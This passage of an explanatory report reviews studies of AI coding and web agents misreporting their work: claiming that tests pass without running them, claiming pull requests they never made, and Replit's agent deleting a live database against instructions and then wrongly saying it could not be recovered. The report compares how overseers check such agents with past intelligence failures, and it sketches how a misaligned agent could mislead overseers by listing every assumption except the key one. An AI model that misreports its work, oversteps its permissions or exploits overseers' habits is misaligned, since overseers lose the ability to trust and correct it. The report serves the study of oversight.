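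Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found more blatant examples by comparing agents' claims with the logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running them. Another reported that it had created pull request number 117, but the log contained no command to create one. Their study doesn't establish how common such claims are, because the model they used to judge claims agreed poorly with human labels and tended to judge in the agent's favor.

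### What users complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a model to search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent about its own work. Typically the agent said something was finished or working, and the developer replied that it wasn't. In more than a quarter of the episodes with inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, and in effect reported meeting a condition it hadn't met.

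This is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared directly with the 37% of reports that Yang and colleagues found. It leaves out every false claim that the developer believed, as well as problems that the developer noticed and fixed without complaining. A single wrong count is enough to put a report in the 37%, even if nobody would have complained about it.

The share of complaints about inaccurate reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but this doesn't show that agents misreported more often. Complaints of all kinds became less frequent over that period, and those about faulty code and misdiagnosed problems shrank as a proportion of the total, which raises the share of the rest. The rise was also statistically significant only when the researchers pooled sessions from code editors with sessions from the command line.

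The three studies share some of their data. All the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study and in Yang and colleagues' study come from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers agreed to share, as do more than a quarter of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study. The 339 admitted claims came from episodes that Tang and colleagues had already labelled. About 83% of SWE-chat's sessions used Claude Code. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All the sessions also date from before May 2026, so newer models may report better or worse.

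All of the measurements so far also concern coding, where a programmer can often check an agent's claim by running the program. There may be no equally quick check when an agent has negotiated with a supplier or searched legal documents, and these studies provide no error rate for such work.

### Descriptions that sit beside the code

When an agent opens a pull request, it writes a description that reviewers see next to the diff. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 of these descriptions from five agents and rated 1.7% as highly inconsistent with the code. The rate varied by agent, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

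The rating came from a formula that checked whether the description was long enough for the size of the change, whether files of the kinds it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. On 600 descriptions that people had labelled by hand, the formula caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, so 1.7% is probably too low. People then sorted 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. The most common fault was claiming changes that the agent hadn't made (45.4%), while 22.0% left out significant changes.

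Human programmers also write poor descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used a language model trained on code to score how closely descriptions matched their diffs. Agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93. But such a score mainly reflects whether the text and the code are about the same thing. If an agent wrote "Added refund handling and tests" but had added no tests, the description would probably still score well.

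The gap between 1.7% and 37% is largely due to differences in what the researchers checked. Gong and colleagues looked for obvious mismatches between a description and the files that changed. Yang and colleagues checked individual claims, including whether a feature worked, whether a fix had reached the right place and why something had failed. A diff isn't enough to verify most of those claims. The agent that rebuilt the plugin could have described every edit correctly and still been wrong about whether the plugin would start. Together, the studies suggest that agents describe their changes more reliably than what those changes achieved.

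Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. They may have lost confidence when they noticed the mismatch, but some of the inconsistent pull requests were probably unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which remain when an agent opens a pull request and never completes the work.

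### A false statement about recovery

In one of the best-known failures of a coding agent, the agent made a false claim that no diff or log would have exposed. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent. The Register reported that month that the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes without permission.

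The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it, but told him he couldn't get the data back. It said that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The log could have shown that the agent ran the deletion, but not whether the platform kept a usable copy, which depended on how Replit had built its service. Lemkin had to test for himself the agent's claim that the data couldn't be restored. If he had believed it, he might have permanently lost data that was recoverable.

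### Why none of this requires an intent to deceive

Lemkin accused the agent of lying, as users often do when a report is false, but a confident guess about how Replit worked would explain the agent's statement about the rollback just as well. The statement made the agent's mistake look worse than it was, which would be odd if the agent were trying to cover it up.

The studies compare agents' reports with the records, and that comparison can't reveal a motive. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine from the log what caused 48% of the inaccurate reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no evidence that the drift towards abandoned plans was intentional. An agent's plan is still in the conversation when it writes its report, so the agent may reuse the plan as an outline.

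Ordinary errors can produce very misleading reports. One agent Yang and colleagues studied ran a program that checks code for mistakes, but filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". It saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the program could print the same summary alongside warnings. The agent drew a false conclusion from real but incomplete output, because its filter would have removed any warnings.

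Training may also encourage overstatement. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers reward models for working code and for responses that sound complete, because these are easier to measure than honest reporting. A model trained this way could learn to end its work with "Everything is working" whether or not it had checked. They didn't test this hypothesis.

OpenAI named one of the evaluations in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) "Blocker Deception", which implies a motive. A model might conceal a missing file to make its work look finished, or it might work around the problem and not consider it worth mentioning. The overseer would receive the same report in both cases.

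## Do summaries of the agent's steps help people find errors?

Many agents describe each step as they work, often with screenshots and a short summary of every few steps. Researchers call this display a *trace*. A trace is easier to read than an action log and more detailed than the agent's final report, but the agent usually writes the descriptions, so they can contain the same mistakes as that report.

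*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using a trace. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files while a person watches or steps in.

### Three items in the cart, or two?

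In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, save a recipe site's tuna appetizers to a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser, or try again.

Among the completed attempts, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong. In the wrong pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

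The aquarium errors were harder to spot. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the right total. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

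Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed wrong. This approach catches absurd answers, but a saving calculated from a guessed price looks as believable as one calculated from a real price. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse without the trace.

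### A flowchart, a cited text and a checklist

The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants saw a question and the agent's final answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

| Display | What it contained | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
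|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants judged wrong answers least accurately with the display that focused most on the agent's process, and most accurately with the one that focused least on it. This ranking is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study doesn't establish it. The percentages in the third column represent only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display also had its own three questions, which may explain some of the difference. Participants could answer "insufficient information", which the researchers counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations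 but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Others were reassured just because there was evidence, and some of them hadn't opened all the screenshots.

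A sensible process is weak evidence of a correct answer because agents often plan well and then carry out one step incorrectly. A flowchart of the aquarium task might show the agent looking up the daily prices, looking up the pass prices and comparing the totals. A careful person would take the same steps, but the flowchart wouldn't show that the agent had guessed one of the prices.

People sometimes find errors by looking at the process. For one question, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant saw that the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children, and correctly rejected the answer. So people can spot a missing step in a process summary, but they are much less likely to spot a step that the agent did badly.

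### What a list shows that a story leaves out

A narrative summary describes what the agent did, which gives it no natural place for what the agent didn't find or didn't consider. A list of assumptions and missing information has a place for both. For the aquarium, it might read:

- Youth price: not found, so estimated.
- Assumes the family doesn't live in Washington State.

A parent in Seattle could reject the answer after reading the second line, without opening the trace or knowing how the agent works, because the parent knows where the family lives, information the agent may have no way to get. The same approach would help with the branch deletion. A narrative might say "I listed the branches, picked out the old ones and deleted them," whereas a list might include "Assumes that any branch whose name starts with 'feature-' is old" and "Not checked: who last worked on each branch."

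Participants in the second study praised the assumptions and wanted to know about other paths the agent could have taken. One preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays conveyed unwarranted confidence. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants liked having the work divided into steps, but one similarly objected that the agent hadn't explained why it chose one option over others.

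The specification may also have worked partly because it was awkward. Several participants felt lost without an account of what the agent had done. Participants turned to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing whether this discomfort makes people think harder.

These lists were probably better than a real product's would be, because the researchers wrote them by hand and already knew which answers were wrong. But the lists repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly claimed in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed that requirement as met. An agent that writes its own list also can't include assumptions it hasn't identified.

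### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist and assumptions into the trace. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one it couldn't settle, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Clicking on an item took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of questions with interfaces, which they hadn't done in the second study. Participants had about five minutes per question and could search the web.

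Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new interface. The counts behind those averages, which follow from the published figures, are less encouraging:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
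| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. The gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary trace. Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but with so few people, this difference could be due to chance.

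The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. An overseer who feels unsure can look again or ask a colleague. With the new interface, participants were about equally sure in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Participants accepted only 11 wrong answers with each interface, so this needs repeating on a larger scale.

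Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the green ticks may be partly responsible, because a tick conveys the same certainty whether or not the agent was right. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One question asked for the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film under two hours long and available on a particular streaming service. The agent answered that no film qualified. It had overlooked *Nosferatu the Vampyre*, and a reader could confirm every fact in the trace without discovering this.

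Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life. If so, people at work might rely more on the ticks than participants did.

### An explanation helps when it makes checking cheaper

Researchers had seen this pattern before agents became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested 1,626 people on judging beer and book reviews and answering logic questions from law school admission tests. An AI about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommendation.

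People weren't significantly more accurate with the explanations than with the confidence score alone. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer improved people's decisions when the AI was right, but made them more likely to accept its answer when it was wrong, which researchers call *overreliance*. The third task, book reviews, was an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people.

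Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right, rather than simply being too trusting. They tested this with 731 people and a set of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. The AI explained its answer by highlighting a path to the exit it chose. When it was wrong, the path went through a wall.

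On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. On the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve, it reduced overreliance, because following a line and looking for a crossed wall was much easier than searching the maze. Some people instead got the same path in words, as a list such as "left, up, right". This worked no better than giving no explanation. Readers had to trace each direction through the maze themselves.

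In a further test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Both results suggest that people will check an AI's work if the check is easy enough or matters enough to them.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental results. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Three of the other 24 showed the same advantage, but in those cases people did as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so a new test might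 show a less clear pattern.

Fok and Weld's principle also explains the missing film. A highlighted path can prove that a maze has a way out, but they suggest that a person would need to see the shortest path to every exit to verify which one is closest. Similarly, a screenshot can prove that an apartment costs $700 a month, but not that it is the cheapest in Detroit. An agent's trace usually shows the path to only one answer.

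An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached its answer. If an agent guesses that a branch is abandoned and links to a record showing no changes for 14 months, the overseer can check the date without knowing what led to the guess. An honest account of the agent's reasoning, however, may give the overseer nothing to check.

### Do newer experiments agree?

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the last read an explanation written by a language model.

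| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Share of all answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted (approximate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last row follows from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because people who accept almost everything will be right about most of the good answers. An overseer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the rise in undetected errors. The model was instructed to justify the answer, so this was a test of one-sided explanations, although the model sometimes argued against a wrong answer. The three paragraphs were also a kind of summary, but in the source's own words, and people who read them caught errors about as well as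 people who had the whole article. The whole article seemed to help more when an answer drew on several parts of it.

People may accept fewer wrong answers when they see arguments for and against an answer than when they see only an argument in favor. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. People accepted 54% of the wrong answers shown without an explanation, 58% of those shown with an argument in favor, and 47% of those shown with arguments for and against. With only 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues also saw less overreliance in a pilot study when the display highlighted evidence for the alternative answer, but people weren't more accurate overall.

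Links to the underlying evidence look more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) applies the idea to web agents. The system finds the pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the important parts highlighted. If the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

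Fourteen people used this system for half of their tasks and an ordinary list of source links for the other half. They got 46 of 56 answers right with the live pages and 42 of 56 with the links. Correct answers took an average of 130 seconds with the live pages and 168 with the links, and people reported less effort with the live pages. As in the third Microsoft study, the clear benefit was speed. The researchers also examined 96 agent runs and judged that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer, so a good selection can save a lot of reading. But the system, by design, leaves out abandoned searches and blocked pages, which often show what the agent failed to find.

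### Harmful steps and misleading agents

Nearly all of these experiments asked people whether an answer was correct. An overseer also needs to know whether the agent did any damage while producing it. An agent could calculate the right aquarium price after sending the family's details to the wrong website, and its answer would still pass every item on a checklist of what the answer must satisfy. A checklist for an agent that takes actions would also have to cover what the agent must not do.

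The agents in the Microsoft studies made mistakes but weren't trying to hide them. The web pages an agent visits can still be deceptive. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people supervising agents on pages designed to manipulate visitors, for instance into agreeing to personalized advertising. Supervision helped the agents avoid more of the traps, but it also narrowed people's attention and increased their mental workload.

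A misaligned agent, or one under an attacker's control, could exploit the habits these experiments found. It could describe a sensible process, cite real evidence for each step, and list its assumptions but omit the important one. An overseer who checked every assumption listed would find them all true.

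## What happened when leaders relied on intelligence summaries, and when they read raw reports?

Governments had to choose between summaries and raw material long before anyone supervised AI agents. *Raw intelligence* is what a service collects, such as an intercepted message, a satellite photograph or notes from an interview with an informant. *Finished intelligence* is an analyst's written assessment of what that material means. Leaders mostly read finished intelligence because there is far too much raw material for them to read.

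Investigators of several of the worst intelligence failures have reconstructed what leaders read and what their agencies had on file at the time. Some leaders trusted a summary that the evidence didn't support, while others read the original reports and still got the answer wrong.

### Conclusions without the evidence behind them

*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1958) uses the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient can't easily judge whether the conclusion is right and has to decide how far to trust the sender. Any large institution has to work this way, because nobody at the top could read everything, but people tend to leave out their doubts along with the evidence.

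The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes a chain of conclusions, each based largely on the one before. In 2002, American agencies estimated that Iraq had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons of chemical weapons agents, much of it in the past year. They relied largely on an earlier judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons that spring. That judgment relied largely on the presence of a particular kind of tanker truck at ammunition depots, a detail that readers of the estimate never learned. Analysts thought the truck might be there to clean up chemical leaks, but one of them later said it could also have been a water truck for putting out fires.

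Supervisors often couldn't catch such problems. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the manager who approved a report frequently hadn't read the raw intelligence behind it. Managers reviewed new analysts' work more closely, but often only edited the work of senior analysts. One analyst's opinion could therefore reach the president before anyone with the same knowledge had checked it.

### Curveball and the people who never met him

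Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the United States accused it of making biological weapons in factories mounted on trucks and rail cars. Almost all the evidence came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a panel President Bush had appointed, traces how his story reached the top of the government.

Germany's intelligence service interviewed Curveball and wouldn't let the Americans question him. Translators turned his English and Arabic into another European language, and the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which handles human sources, translated the reports into English. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that this caused some misunderstandings. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon service sent out almost 100 of his reports. It considered itself a "conduit" and didn't try to find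 out whether he was truthful, leaving that to the analysts. But the analysts had only the reports, so they could judge only whether the story was plausible.

Only one American met Curveball before the war. In May 2000, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA tested him for exposure to a biological agent, because Curveball claimed to have survived an accident with one that killed his coworkers. The test was inconclusive, but the employee noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English. The Germans had refused earlier meetings partly on the grounds that he spoke no English.

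He wasn't the only person to have doubts. The following table shows what happened to the main ones:

| When | The doubt | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The only American to meet Curveball worried about his drinking | He told CIA colleagues informally, and put it in writing on February 4, 2003 |
| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and couldn't find him | CIA weapons analysts knew, but analysts at other agencies didn't |
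| 2001 | Images showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took | Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service thought much of his reporting was true, but found some of his behavior typical of fabricators | CIA analysts continued to trust his technical detail |
| Autumn 2002 | A German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator | The division chief says he told three offices, but thought it was "no big deal" |
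| December 2002 | A CIA manager argued that nobody had properly vetted him | A memo about the meeting played down her objections |
| January 2003 | A CIA station abroad reported that nobody had been able to verify his story | Secretary of State Colin Powell wasn't told before presenting it to the United Nations on February 5 |

The division chief assumed that the agencies had other evidence for the mobile factories and couldn't imagine that Curveball was "it". The people who doubted Curveball didn't know how much depended on him. Their doubts hadn't reached the readers of the estimate, who knew how much depended on the factories.

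The December memo shows how a summary can weaken an objection without leaving it out. Its author considered the CIA's biological weapons analyst, who believed Curveball, the "master" of the case. The memo first listed the reasons to believe Curveball's story. His reports were detailed and technical, images confirmed that the buildings he described existed, and American contractors had copied his design and found that it worked. A competent engineer could have supplied all of this and still invented the factories. The memo mentioned further down that the Germans might be losing confidence in Curveball.

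Officials disagree about how far up the CIA the warnings went. The division chief says he told the deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator. He says he also mentioned problems with the reporting to the director, George Tenet, by phone the night before Powell's speech. Tenet says they didn't discuss it. In a statement posted by the Federation of American Scientists, McLaughlin denied knowing before the speech that a likely fabricator had supplied some of the material. The WMD Commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but thought the criticism became milder when it was written down and as it moved up the chain of command.

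It isn't even certain what Curveball claimed. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, five German officials said he had never claimed to have produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. According to the American reports, he claimed that one factory began production in 1997. In December 2003, the Pentagon officer responsible for those reports told the Senate committee that Curveball had never claimed the project produced biological agents. The Pentagon withdrew that statement a month later, and the officer explained that he had misread some of the reports in his haste. The CIA couldn't use the original interview transcripts to settle the matter because the Germans had refused to share them, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

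If Powell had read all 100 reports, he would have found detailed accounts of factories that didn't exist. He needed someone to question the source and check his story against independent records. When CIA analysts did this after the invasion, they soon found evidence that contradicted the story. The source's former supervisors said that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began there. Travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA gained access to him in March 2004 and formally withdrew his reports in May.

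### Firmer at the top than underneath

Curveball's story reached Congress and the White House in a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative kind of joint report, in October 2002. It opened with a short list of *key judgments*. These were often more certain than the text below them, as the Senate Intelligence Committee showed by comparing the two:

| Subject | Body of the estimate | Key judgments |
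|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Assessments that Iraq had some biological agent and had probably stocked chemical agents | "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" |
| Smallpox | An even chance that it was part of Iraq's weapons program, "although credible evidence is limited" | An even chance, with no mention of the limited evidence |
| Small drones | No information linking the current program to biological weapons | "Probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", with a dissent from the Air Force |

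The officials in charge of the smallpox section said they had left out the caveat partly to save space and expected people to read the body too. A State Department analyst, asked whether someone who read only the key judgment would have been misled, answered, "Absolutely." Another pointed out that many readers never get past the key judgments.

The agencies also published an unclassified version, which removed more of the doubt. Analysts had written "we judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating" biological agents, but the public version dropped "we judge". It also left out the admission that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile, and the Air Force's dissent about the drones. It added that Iraq could potentially use biological weapons against the American homeland, which wasn't in the classified judgment it was based on.

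The estimate attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources. But two of the other informants had supplied only one report each, and one of them later retracted his. Another was a defector whom the Pentagon had declared a fabricator in May 2002. The Pentagon's notice didn't withdraw his earlier report, so analysts were using it again by July. The WMD Commission also found that several of the short daily articles prepared for the president on one topic gave the impression of mounting confirmation, even when they all came from the same source. A person supervising an agent could make the same mistake by treating its plan, progress messages and final report as three pieces of evidence.

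The agencies had less than three weeks to write the estimate, though those in charge would have liked about three months. Several analysts thought that more time would have improved the wording, but most said it wouldn't have changed their main conclusions. The deeper problem was that analysts had expected to find weapons, and treated the failure to find them as proof that Iraq was hiding them well.

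Neither investigation found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute that had published its own study of the intelligence, thought the pressure had been "unusually intense". The two positions are partly compatible, since analysts can feel pressure without being able to name a judgment it changed.

### Gulf of Tonkin: the missing evidence was in the files

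On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, which almost certainly never happened. President Johnson ordered air strikes in response to the report, and Congress passed a resolution that gave him wide authority to use force in Southeast Asia.

The officer commanding the two ships had doubts within hours. He reported that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the supposed boats and torpedoes, and recommended a full review before any further action. Officials in Washington put more weight on intercepted North Vietnamese messages supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications. These messages seemed to be the enemy's own account.

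In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a classified study from 2001, the NSA historian Hanyok distinguished between what the intercepts contained and what the agency reported. A listening post had intercepted an order for boats to prepare for military operations and warned of an attack on the destroyers, but the order didn't name the destroyers as a target. Other messages concerned fuel and towing, because that night the North Vietnamese navy was recovering boats damaged on August 2.

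The most influential piece of evidence looked like a North Vietnamese report of the battle. Hanyok concluded that NSA had joined two unrelated messages into one translation. In a field station's earlier translation, the North Vietnamese had "sacrificed two comrades", but in NSA's version they had lost two ships. Hanyok couldn't find the original Vietnamese text.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) reports that nearly 90% of the intercepts that would have contradicted the account of an attack were left out of the reports sent to the Pentagon and the White House. Radio operators and NSA analysts had access to the full set, while the president and his advisers had a selection of translations and summaries. The president and his advisers may have believed they were reading raw intelligence, since an enemy message in English looks like an original document, but someone had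 already selected and translated the messages and had assembled the most important one.

Historians now largely accept that there was no second attack. They disagree more about why NSA's reporting was wrong. According to a press account reproduced in History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok*, Hanyok believed that NSA officers had distorted the intelligence to cover up their own mistakes. If so, they would not have needed a request from the White House to do it. Louis Giles, NSA's policy director, wrote in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) that Hanyok's case against the second attack was even more convincing than earlier ones, but he disputed the charge that NSA had kept decision makers from seeing the full story. Hanyok defended his account in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Because the key original is missing, it may be impossible to prove what the translators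 intended.

Either way, anyone who read the full set of intercepts would have had good reason to question the summary. NSA already had the contrary evidence in its files, whereas the CIA had to wait years for access to Curveball. According to the National Security Archive, NSA didn't release Hanyok's study to the public until 2005, after a researcher had requested it and *The New York Times* had reported that senior officials were trying to block it. Some of them reportedly feared comparisons with Iraq.

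### Stalin as his own analyst

Leaders who read raw reports can still misjudge them if they have already decided what the reports mean. Stalin received many warnings from his spies in the months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, and the Washington Examiner's *Stalin’s Blindness* quotes several. In September 1940, a source in Berlin reported that Hitler intended to "resolve problems in the east" the following spring. In March 1941, the Soviet mission in Bucharest passed on Romanian information that Germany would attack Ukraine in two or three months.

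Stalin analyzed intelligence himself and believed that Hitler wouldn't attack the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain. Five days before the invasion, his security service sent him a warning from an informant in the German air force's headquarters. Stalin wrote an obscene reply on it, calling the informant a spreader of disinformation rather than a source.

Stalin read some original reports, but his subordinates had learned which ones to send. He had removed Ivan Proskurov, a head of military intelligence who refused to give him better news. According to a review quoted on the blog Zenpundit, Proskurov's successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that didn't fit what Stalin already thought. A supervisor who punishes bad news can distort the raw material as well as the summaries.

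Historians also disagree about how obvious the truth was. Holloway points out in *Stalin and Intelligence* that some of the reports conflicted. Germany was spreading false explanations for its troop movements, so Stalin was right to suspect disinformation, though he suspected the wrong reports. Much of the best-known case against him comes from *What Stalin Knew*, by former CIA officer David Murphy. According to a HistoryNet article of the same title, Murphy had only superficial access to Russian archives and relied largely on published document collections, so the record may be incomplete.

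### Pearl Harbor: originals without context

By 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. They called the product Magic and protected it so carefully that few people could study it. Officers carried the translations in locked pouches to a small group that included the president but not the commanders in Hawaii. They waited while each person read the translations, then took them away. Recipients usually couldn't keep copies, so they had trouble comparing one week's messages with the next.

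In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. Readers couldn't tell from the text alone whether this was a plan for an air raid. It looks like one in hindsight, but Japan was also collecting information about ships in other ports, and some American officers thought the grid was merely a way to shorten reports.

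In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Wohlstetter argued that Washington had many clues to the attack, but they were scattered among several agencies. Reports pointing towards an attack on Siberia or Southeast Asia obscured some clues, bureaucracy and secrecy delayed others, and nobody at the center put them together. The officials who read Magic, the decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, had authentic text, but they also needed an analyst with the time and access to compare it with all the other intelligence.

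It is disputed whether even a good analyst could have foreseen the attack on Pearl Harbor. None of the diplomatic messages announced the attack, and the Americans could read very little of Japan's main naval code. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* blames both missing information and officials' failure to assess the signs they had. If the missing information mattered more, better summaries would have made little difference.

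### A Pentagon office with its own conclusions

Before the Iraq war, staff working for Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, reviewed intelligence about Iraq and al-Qaeda. They reached stronger conclusions than the intelligence agencies had, and presented them to senior officials. For example, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said at a February 2007 hearing that Feith's office had cited as "key" evidence of Iraqi involvement an alleged meeting in Prague between a leader of the September 11 hijackers and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The agencies doubted that the meeting had happened, and had told the government so.

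The Federation of American Scientists' *IG Report on DoD Intel Office* quotes the Pentagon inspector general's finding that Feith's office had acted inappropriately by producing and circulating "alternative intelligence assessments", some of them inconsistent with the intelligence agencies' consensus. DVIDS's *IG Report* (2007), a Defense Department account, emphasizes that he also found the work legal and authorized. Feith's former office submitted a long list of what it considered errors in the draft report. In The New York Sun's *Pre-War Intel Inappropriate but not Illegal*, Feith called it "bizarre" to describe authorized work as inappropriate.

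The inspector general's finding was about rival assessments, although people often cite this as a case of unvetted reports going straight to policymakers. Senior officials received a second summary, from an office that had given some reports more credit than the professional analysts did. It was reasonable in principle to question the agencies' consensus, which was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons at the time. The danger was that the office's readers might accept a disputed report as fact if they didn't also see the reasons for doubting it.

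### Is an agent's log more like Curveball or an intercept?

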